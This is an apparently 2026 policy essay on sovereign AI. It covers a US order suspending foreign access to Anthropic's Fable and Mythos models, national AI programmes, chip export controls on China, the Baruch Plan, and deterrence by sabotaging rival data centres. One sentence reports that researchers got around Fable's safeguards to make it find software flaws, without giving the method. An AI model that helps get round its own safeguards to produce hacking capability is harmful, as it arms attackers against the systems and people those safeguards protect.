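On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on a Friday evening to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

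The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find software flaws. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one from China's Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. If so, the order kept very little hacking ability from foreigners.

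In a letter on 26 June, the US government allowed a list of American organisations to use Mythos again. Tech Policy Press reported that the letter also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful new models, along with staff and computing power to test them. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls and set no criteria for doing so.

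OpenAI launched its newest model, GPT-5.6, in stages for similar reasons. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies that the US government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it did this voluntarily at the government's request, Fortune (2026) reported, and it released the model broadly on 9 July. In early August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such cases but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Foreign governments therefore couldn't read the rules that might decide their access to the next model.

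The order reversed an offer Anthropic had made less than two weeks earlier, when it extended access to an earlier version of Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy (2026) recounts in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, but that did not protect anyone's access either.

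IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, doubts that Washington meant to hurt Europe. It thinks export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available, and notes that Americans lost the models too. If so, the episode is a better test of how states respond to losing access, because the United States wasn't punishing anybody's AI programme. Governments that depend on American models still have reason to worry, since an accidental cut-off stops their hospitals and companies from using the models just as a deliberate one would.

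### The speeches

The European Commission first responded partly by asking for its access to be restored. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures shouldn't discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI* (Newman, 2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation on frontier AI and said Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Regnier also said the episode showed that Europe needed more technological independence.

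French politicians mostly stressed independence. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Within three days, the government's AI advisers, the French AI and Digital Council, published proposals for greater European autonomy in *Dependence Day* (2026). In August, the French minister Jean-Noël Barrot was still warning of a "kill switch" that foreigners could use to coerce or punish Europe (The National, 2026).

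The argument in Britain was more about defence. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the country's own AI capability was the central question for national security. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, complained that Britain had put safety rules ahead of building competitive AI.

According to Semafor, India was already pushing for independence in AI before the order, partly because Washington and Beijing were both tightening control of their technology, but years of low investment in computing and a late start on domestic models were holding it back. Its largest group of new projects came after a summit in Delhi in February.

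### The money

The European Union published its main plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the cut-off, so it can't have been a response to it. The plan aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software, though Nolan reports that the Commission hadn't settled how to finance it. One of its two proposed laws would triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Under the plan, only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

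In July the Commission offered €10 billion towards seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. It hopes private investors will add €20 billion, according to AP's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The sites would more than double the EU's public AI computing power. But the Commission had announced the programme in February 2025, so the cut-off can at most have sped it up or protected its budget.

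A September funding round makes the French developer Mistral look like the clearest winner, but it was already discussing nearly the same terms in June. It raised €3 billion, the largest sale of shares ever by a European technology company, at a valuation of €21 billion. Its finance chief said that politics had affected access to AI and that customers needed to protect their supply, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*. In June, four days after the order, Nolan reported that Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, or about €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion at the exchange rate in the same article.

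The newest commitment is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) calls it a historic public-private effort in sovereign AI research. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a planned non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in money, computing time and engineering help. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

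This is a real shared programme that began after the cut-off, but it is too small to produce a rival to Fable. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time. That is €160 million a year, while Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. The seven governments are considering a contribution of 100 million chip-hours a year, the output of roughly 11,400 chips running nonstop, or about a ninth of one gigafactory. The laboratory also plans to work on simulation, models of the physical world and tools for scientists, which suggests its founders don't mainly want another chatbot.

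Europe has yet to make its largest decision, which is how much to set aside for AI in the EU's 2028–2034 budget. In November, 59 founders and scientists asked EU leaders to reserve money specifically for AI and warned that anything left out of the budget wouldn't exist before 2035, according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The budget should show whether the cut-off changed what Europeans are willing to pay for.

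### Which came first?

The best count of government programmes is in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS lists 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries and the EU by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments started 51 of them in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026.

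At least 143 of the 184 projects therefore began before 2026, and most of the other 41 must have begun before the Anthropic order of 12 June, because the count stops only eighteen days after it. The pace of new projects had also slowed slightly before the cut-off. The claim that the order set off a worldwide wave of sovereign AI is wrong because the wave came first, though the count can't rule out another wave since.

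Some developers did react within days. On 13 June the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model and advertised it as available across borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat all three as responses to the US order. But training a large model takes longer than a few days, so at most the order affected when these developers released their models and how they advertised them.

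Unreliable access still affects what governments build, but counting only the projects they start after a cutoff misses those they began because they expected one. European governments had been worrying about American reliability since at least 2025, because of tariffs and Trump's demand that Denmark surrender Greenland. CNAS thinks fear of losing foreign suppliers is one reason more countries are training models from scratch. For these governments, the June order confirmed a risk they had already started paying to reduce.

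The experiment has other limits. Nineteen days is too short to plan a data centre, and access came back before most governments could have changed a budget. Foreigners also lost mainly paid access, which is one of the weakest forms of participation. No country had owned part of Anthropic's project or voted on its decisions, so the experiment can't show how governments would react to losing ownership or a vote, or whether a vote would have prevented the cutoff.

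### A ranking of countries that lasted four months

An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, might have provided a cleaner comparison. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced import limits, and about two dozen, including China and Russia, could buy almost none.

The rule put France and Germany in the favoured group but left out Poland and Portugal, although all four are in the EU's single market. If the rule had lasted, researchers could have checked whether countries just outside the favoured group put more effort into their own AI than similar countries just inside it.

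According to Just Security, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies. Four months was too short for a country's status under the rule to affect much. France, Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the eighteen favoured countries and India and the United Arab Emirates were not, but all six have backed sovereign AI projects. This is very weak evidence, but it does not suggest that better access to chips made any government content to rely on renting AI models.

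The rule's short duration may have mattered more than its contents. Within eighteen months, the US government ranked its partners, dropped the ranking, encouraged everyone to buy American AI, then briefly banned all foreigners from using the best American systems. A government deciding how much to rely on American suppliers has to allow for more changes like these.

### Accepting American systems and building anyway

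The US government has mostly been trying to sell American AI abroad. A July 2025 plan says the government should make sure allies are "building on American technology" (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*). The American AI Exports Program promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri, two researchers at CNAS, argue that the programme will succeed only if it also meets the demand for sovereignty, which many countries want to define for themselves (summarised in Boston Global Forum, 2026, *CNAS Insight*).

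Members of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, cooperate on supplies of chips and critical minerals to counter Chinese AI. They include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026. The June order applied to citizens of all these countries. Bertuzzi reports that the EU was preparing to join when it lost its own access, a setback for Europeans who wanted closer ties with Washington.

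The most generous offers have gone to the Gulf. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI then looked for similar partnerships with other governments. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* also lists a $3.5 billion cloud service that Oracle runs for Abu Dhabi's government on more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips.

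None of the main recipients has stopped building.

| Country | Share in American AI | What it builds as well |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE; a government cloud run by Oracle | Falcon, trained in Abu Dhabi; K2-Think, based on Alibaba's Qwen |
| Saudi Arabia | Nvidia chips for Humain, a state-owned company | ALLaM, an Arabic model |
| South Korea | Nvidia chips; membership of Pax Silica | Large Korean models trained from scratch |
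| Japan | Membership of Pax Silica | A public cloud programme, and other projects that make it one of the two biggest spenders |
| Britain | Membership of Pax Silica; early testing of Fable | Programmes in computing, models and data |

The UAE seems to want a stake in AI from many countries. It buys American hardware and adapts a Chinese model, and G42 has invested in Domyn, the Italian company that the European Commission chose to lead a large open model, according to Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект*. A government this rich can join the leader's project and still keep alternatives to it. The US could prevent this only by forbidding the alternatives in its terms, and the UAE might then reject those terms.

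South Korea has gone further than most countries in building its own model. A group of companies led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1 from scratch with government support and published its weights in December 2025. The developers say they want to reduce Korea's reliance on foreign models whose weights are secret. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, of which it uses 33 billion for each token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token. OpenAI used roughly ten times as many for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

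So even an ambitious programme in a rich country with good access to chips is far from the frontier. South Korea trained the model on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips, so American sales made it possible. Mistral also depends on American sales. In July it agreed to let Microsoft help pay for more computing in Europe, including Nvidia's newest chips, according to Raconteur's *Microsoft, Samsung expand presence in Europe’s sovereign AI market with Mistral deals*. These deals may make the partner better able to build its own systems without reducing its wish for independence.

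Access to American systems fairly clearly hasn't ended these countries' national programmes, but it may have made them smaller. Nobody knows whether, without the American offers, the UAE would have spent its Stargate money on a larger Emirati model, or Japan would have helped build a European one.

### What sovereign projects are for

Very few of the 184 sovereign AI projects are attempts to match the frontier, so their number is not strong evidence against relying on participation. CNAS classes 59% of them as infrastructure, such as data centres and schemes that give researchers computing time, 32% as models and 9% as data. Infrastructure made up 80% of the new projects in the first half of 2026.

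The count also gives equal weight to projects of very different sizes. The University of Cape Town's computing centre has a grant of about $4.2 million, less than 1/800 of the budget of Abu Dhabi's government cloud. Ten countries account for about 90% of the money governments have disclosed, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. CNAS cautions that these sums mix money already spent with announced funding that may never be spent.

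Governments that want a model usually adapt an existing one. Of the 40 model projects in an earlier edition of the index that disclosed how they were built, 19 used an open-weight model as a base, 17 started from scratch and four did both, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. Of the 25 projects that had named their base by June 2026, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Few projects used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries now do.

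About two-thirds of the models built from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Some of these models are still useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, Switzerland's national model, to translate confidential documents, which it did better than one of Meta's models. Ticino wanted to keep its documents under Swiss control, and a seat on the board of an American AI project wouldn't have given it that.

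A few projects aim higher. Domyn is to lead development of an open-weight model with more than 400 billion parameters, and Mistral's chief executive says new funding will give his company about as much computing power as the Chinese laboratories have. If he is right, Mistral could end up several months behind the leaders, as those laboratories are. Its models would then be a genuine alternative to American ones, but Mistral was not founded in response to a loss of access, since it began in 2023, long before anyone lost access to Claude.

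Most of these projects would also fail to protect a country from a wider American cut-off. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one, so about half of all the projects openly depend on an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. Even the new European laboratory has the American chipmaker AMD among its founders. A national data centre with a downloaded model would have kept running on 12 June, but it would still need American chips to expand.

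Governments show signs of slowly moving away from reliance on foreign partners. The share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in the August edition, and about half of the projects started in 2026 have none, though some governments may not have named their suppliers. Stanford HAI finds that advanced models and large-scale computing remain concentrated in a few countries even as more governments adopt sovereign AI strategies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the usual mixture of foreign and domestic technology "partial sovereignty" and thinks policymakers should plan for it openly.

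Most sovereign AI projects are closer to insurance against losing access than to attempts to rival frontier systems. They reduce the damage from a cut-off at a small fraction of the cost of a frontier system. A government with a local data centre and an open model might accept a larger role for American AI, because losing access would hurt it less. CNAS similarly recommends that the US government help other countries build their own capacity with American technology, rather than hope they will adopt it for everything.

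### What middle powers could do instead

For most countries, building a frontier model is among the worst ways to respond to an unreliable AI leader. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that the best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. When the premium is small, a government that loses access can switch to a substitute with little loss. Losing access is much more serious when the premium is large and progress is fast. The US government also has more reason to restrict the best models in that case, because they would give anyone who had them a military advantage.

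Access to frontier AI is worth most to other countries in the same circumstances that make the leading country most likely to withdraw it. This is a problem for people who want to discourage rivals by selling them access. June 2026 was a mild example, because Fable was good enough at hacking to worry Washington, but foreigners could still use other models that were good enough for most work.

The Carnegie researchers mainly advise states to control something that the leader in AI needs. A position in the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan already have, would make the United States reluctant to cut a country off, and it would be valuable in nearly every future the researchers consider. Most governments can't quickly copy Taiwan, which began investing in chipmaking decades before anyone knew how much AI would need it. But a government that already has such a position could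 use it to get better treatment, instead of building a rival model at far greater cost.

Others recommend that states cooperate. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers acting together can preserve a meaningful choice between American and Chinese AI. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, responded to the June order by proposing that the EU share computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The laboratory that seven European states announced in December is a smaller version of this idea, though it includes none of those four countries.

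Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that Europe should race to catch up with American AI models. If Europe's models are only a few percentage points worse, she thinks closing the gap may not be worth the cost, and she would prefer smaller models that use less electricity. Her advice is more persuasive for ordinary business and public services than for defending networks against hackers, where the strongest American models have a much larger advantage.

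All these strategies are easier because Chinese companies publish the weights of models that are only months behind the frontier. Some governments already treat these models as a fallback, even though they distrust the companies that make them. Italy and the Czech Republic, for example, restrict the use of DeepSeek's models over the internet but allow versions that run on local machines.

That fallback also depends on a foreign government. European Commission head Ursula von der Leyen complained in December that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing new models, the copies already downloaded would fall further behind the frontier. Governments relying on them would then have to depend more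 on American suppliers or spend much more on their own models.

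## Would a determined rival build its own system anyway?

Most middle powers want insurance against losing access to someone else's AI. A great power that expects its security to depend on AI wants a system that nobody can take away, which no partner can provide. Even on fair terms, a country with a minority share depends on the goodwill of the largest member, and it would need the system most when that goodwill ran out. The United States, for example, would be unlikely to cancel its own frontier projects in return for a tenth of a Chinese one.

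### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over in stages to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how the terms became stricter before they reached the Soviet Union. In March a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a United Nations agency that would own the world's nuclear raw materials and run every activity with military uses. The agency would spread its reactors and factories across several countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the agreement collapsed.

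Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June, made it much less attractive to Moscow. He removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so the Soviet Union couldn't have blocked its own punishment, which might have included an atomic attack. His plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before getting anything in return. The United States could have stopped halfway through the plan having given up very little.

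A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse, that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. His plan kept the veto and left each country to punish violations under its own laws. In the final vote that December, ten countries supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

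The Soviet bomb programme began during the war and sped up after Hiroshima. It continued throughout the talks, as the American one did, and led to a test in August 1949, four years after the first American test. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the officials in charge of American wartime science, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

The Baruch Plan is weaker evidence than it first looks, because the Soviet Union turned down a poor offer from a government that no longer expected a deal. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, including growing mistrust and clashing interests around the world, and that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Nobody formally offered Moscow the fairer March version. Stalin might well have refused that too, since he was already hurrying to build a bomb, but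 his rejection of the Baruch Plan doesn't show that he would have.

A minority share may be even less reassuring in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a country has enough nuclear weapons to strike back after an attack, additional weapons add little. AI has no obvious point beyond which more capability adds little. A rival with a modest system of its own might still feel unsafe, and one with only a share in somebody else's would have more reason to worry.

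### China's plans came before the controls

China set out to make its own chips and lead in AI years before the United States restricted its access to AI chips. In 2014 the government created a national investment fund for the chip industry, which raised about 139 billion yuan (more than $20 billion) in its first round. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 70% of core components and materials in key industries by 2025. A 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) also describes self-sufficiency in advanced chips as a long-standing top priority for the government.

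The main American controls date from October 2022, too late to have caused these plans, but earlier American measures may have strengthened them. In 2018 Washington briefly cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American parts, and in 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, which made relying on foreign chips look much riskier. As with Europe's Ariane rocket, the wish for independence existed before the restrictions, which then won it more supporters.

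### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

Supporters say the controls have kept China short of computing power, while critics say the same controls pushed China to make better chips and more efficient models. The evidence for the first claim is stronger, mainly because computing power is easier to count.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's central estimate. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its chips are far faster. Measured in H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, Huawei's output equals 880,000 chips and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power. David Feith cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's output at 1–2% of American production.

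Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As the memory shortage eases, it will matter more that the chips themselves are weak, because American and allied controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of Chinese factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

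China has much more computing power than its own factories can supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100s, roughly an eighth of the world's supply, with a plausible range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of China's computing power | Estimated H100 equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
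| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

By other estimates, smuggling accounts for more of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100s through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, conclude from trade data that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. By any of these estimates, most of China's computing power comes from foreign chips. Even the Chinese chips are partly foreign, since Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

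Chinese models are perhaps six to nine months behind the best American ones, but this doesn't show that the controls achieved little. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The lag therefore reflects what Chinese companies can do with leaky controls and some distillation. They would probably be further behind with only domestic chips.

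Critics of the controls also have some evidence. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force, and that scarcity probably encouraged many of the innovations in Chinese open models. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, reports that Chinese developers turned to efficiency, partly by trading precision in calculations for speed and lower cost. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has thanked President Trump, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

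Ren has an interest in saying so, because the controls removed his strongest competitor from much of his home market. The wider evidence rests mostly on timing. Demand for AI chips grew nearly everywhere after 2022, and Chinese production would probably have grown with it even without the controls. Efficient models also save money, so Chinese companies had reason to develop them even with plenty of chips.

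Still, both sides can be right, because the controls could reduce what China can do now while making it try harder. Companies probably increased their efforts the most. Beijing already wanted domestic chips, but Chinese technology companies wanted the best chips available, which were Nvidia's. When Washington cut off Nvidia's best chips, Huawei gained customers that Beijing had struggled to find for it.

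Which effect matters more depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. If that happens before 2030, China could lose the race for lack of computing power before its chip industry catches up. If it takes twenty years, the export controls may have helped create a competitor that no longer needs American chips.

A stricter version of the experiment began on 19 November 2026, when a new US rule took effect. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use new American chips to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress had expected the computing power Chinese companies could rent abroad to grow from about one million H100s at the end of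 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

Tencent has said its next models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba has said it might scale back its data-centre plans, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Z.ai may delay the release of its next model from November to 2027, and Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia. These are early signs that the rule will slow Chinese developers. But a scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that he would rather see the restrictions as a "window period" in which China could grow.

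### What Beijing did when Washington reopened sales

When Washington let Nvidia sell chips to China again, Beijing responded mostly by telling its companies not to buy them. One American argument for the sales, made by Trump's adviser David Sacks and others, was that exports would discourage Chinese competitors, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*. If access makes a rival less eager to build, China should instead have slowed its chip programme.

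| Date | Washington or Nvidia | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Washington bans the H20, a weak chip designed for China, then allows it again | Blocks H20 sales in practice from about August |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Washington allows sales of the H200, about six times as powerful, to approved customers | Tells customs to keep the H200 out and companies not to buy it unless necessary |
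| July 2026 | Sales remain legal | Plans to allow limited purchases, possibly under 200,000 chips in total |
| Early November 2026 | Sales remain legal | Holds back approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong |
| Mid-November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping; Washington restricts rentals abroad | Keeps urging companies to use Chinese chips |

By January, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200 chips at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion in all, according to Business Day's *China blocks Nvidia's H200 AI chips despite US export approval* (2026). Chinese officials called companies to meetings and told them not to buy the chips. One person briefed on the matter described the officials' language as basically a ban for now. Officials discussed exceptions for universities and for research and development.

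In July, Beijing relented a little. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200 chips, but had to say how many they wanted and why. Officials wanted the companies to train models on H200s and rely more on Chinese chips to run them. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

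By early November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so Beijing was keeping out roughly two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei will produce in the whole year. Meanwhile, the unofficial price of an eight-H200 server had tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Few governments would keep out that much computing power at such prices unless they cared a great deal about independence.

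On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips there in the previous quarter, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia didn't explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. As of late November, neither government was making it easy for Chinese companies to get the H200.

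Beijing gave no reason for its January order and may have had several. Some analysts thought it wanted leverage before Trump's visit in the spring. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. His explanation is more convincing than the one about leverage, because the restrictions lasted long after the visit.

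If Feldgoise is right, Sacks's theory was partly correct. Good American chips would have made Chinese companies less interested in Huawei's, and Beijing stepped in for that reason. Access can make companies want independence less, but a government that wants independence can refuse access on their behalf.

The episode is still a limited test of participation. Washington offered to sell China components, with a 25% tariff and a cap on volume, but did not offer any part of an American AI project. The chips would also have helped Chinese companies build rival models. Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within months, so Beijing had good reason to doubt that the H200 would stay available, and it might accept a more reliable supplier. But Beijing has now twice turned down most of what Washington offered, which should lower confidence that a better offer would end its programme.

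### What participation could still change

Even if China would build its own system regardless, wider participation could reduce the number of other countries that build one. Few of them could afford to, but each extra competitor can make a race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The allies that make chips and chipmaking tools matter more. China's shortages depend on decisions in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as in Washington. ASML doesn't sell China its most advanced machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that Huawei lacks. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to further restrict equipment sales. A share in the leading AI project could give these countries a reason to cooperate without being pressured. Their participation would then limit what China can build, even though China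 would still want its own system.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns that merging Western efforts into one project could lead China to speed up, try harder to steal the weights, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought's best guess is that the race would intensify overall, though it is unsure. Belfield, by contrast, argues that allies would make an American project less frightening. There is no direct evidence to settle the matter.

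Participation might also make a rival hurry less, which is all Bostrom hopes for; he admits that his proposal wouldn't make America's rivals abandon their own efforts. This is more plausible if China isn't already racing to AGI. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese policymakers as more focused on efficient models, wide adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He attributed this partly to limits on computing power and capital and partly to Beijing's priorities. A government with those aims wants independent chips and good models, but it may not need to be first. An offer that made second place safer could persuade it to take fewer risks. If its aims mainly reflect a shortage of chips, they could change once it has more.

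A rival might also slow down because it thinks racing is dangerous, whether or not it has a share in frontier AI development. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that racing isn't in any state's own interest, because it would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and the winner might not gain complete dominance over the losers. This argument could appeal to a government that would never trust an American promise, because it relies only on that government's concern for its own safety. But leaders may still believe that losing would be worse than the added danger.

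So far Washington and Beijing have agreed to little beyond talking about AI risks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders decided in September 2026 to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. Disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule on rented chips took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A channel could help in an emergency and might let each side hear why the other is worried, but it doesn't limit what either one builds.

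### Threatening a rival's project

Some strategists would rely on threats to restrain a rival that no offer can satisfy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects others to sabotage the attempt. Those states would start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, might attack its data centres. *Against racing to AGI* also treats carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing.

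One clear advantage of deterrence over participation is that it doesn't require the rival to trust the leader. But it does require each side to know roughly how far the other has got, and AI progress is hard to see from outside. A state that underestimated its rival would act too late, while one that overestimated it might attack an ordinary commercial data centre. There is also no obvious point at which an attack would be justified, because a training run for a better chatbot can look much like one for a dangerous system.

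A physical attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war. Cyberattacks are less likely to start one, but the victim may blame the wrong country and can often repair the damage within weeks. Copies of the model weights might survive either kind of attack.

Threats also encourage states to hide what they are doing. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into its secret enrichment programme. AI developers who expected sabotage might similarly move to smaller, hidden sites and share less about their safety problems. Combining deterrence with participation would require persuading a rival to open its laboratories to a partner that was also planning how to damage them.

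### Which states the argument covers

The argument applies fully to a state that thinks AI will decide its security, distrusts the leading country and can pay for a competitive system. China clearly distrusts the United States and can pay for such a system. It probably also thinks AI will decide its security, though Chan's account leaves some doubt about how much China's leaders care about AGI in particular. The United States would almost certainly meet all three conditions if China took the lead.

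Russia may want independence just as much, but it has far less computing power, so it is more likely to adopt Chinese open-weight models than to build its own frontier systems. India and France also want independence, both for status and to protect themselves against being cut off. But neither has much reason to fear an American attack or could easily match American spending. Better terms could lead them to build less, even if they kept some programme of their own.

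The argument is weakest for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which already rely on the United States for their defence and so can more easily trust it with AI. That could change if their confidence in American protection fell much further, and reported private discussions of nuclear weapons in Tokyo and Seoul suggest that it might.

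## Can members be kept from leaking the technology and from fearing a cut-off?

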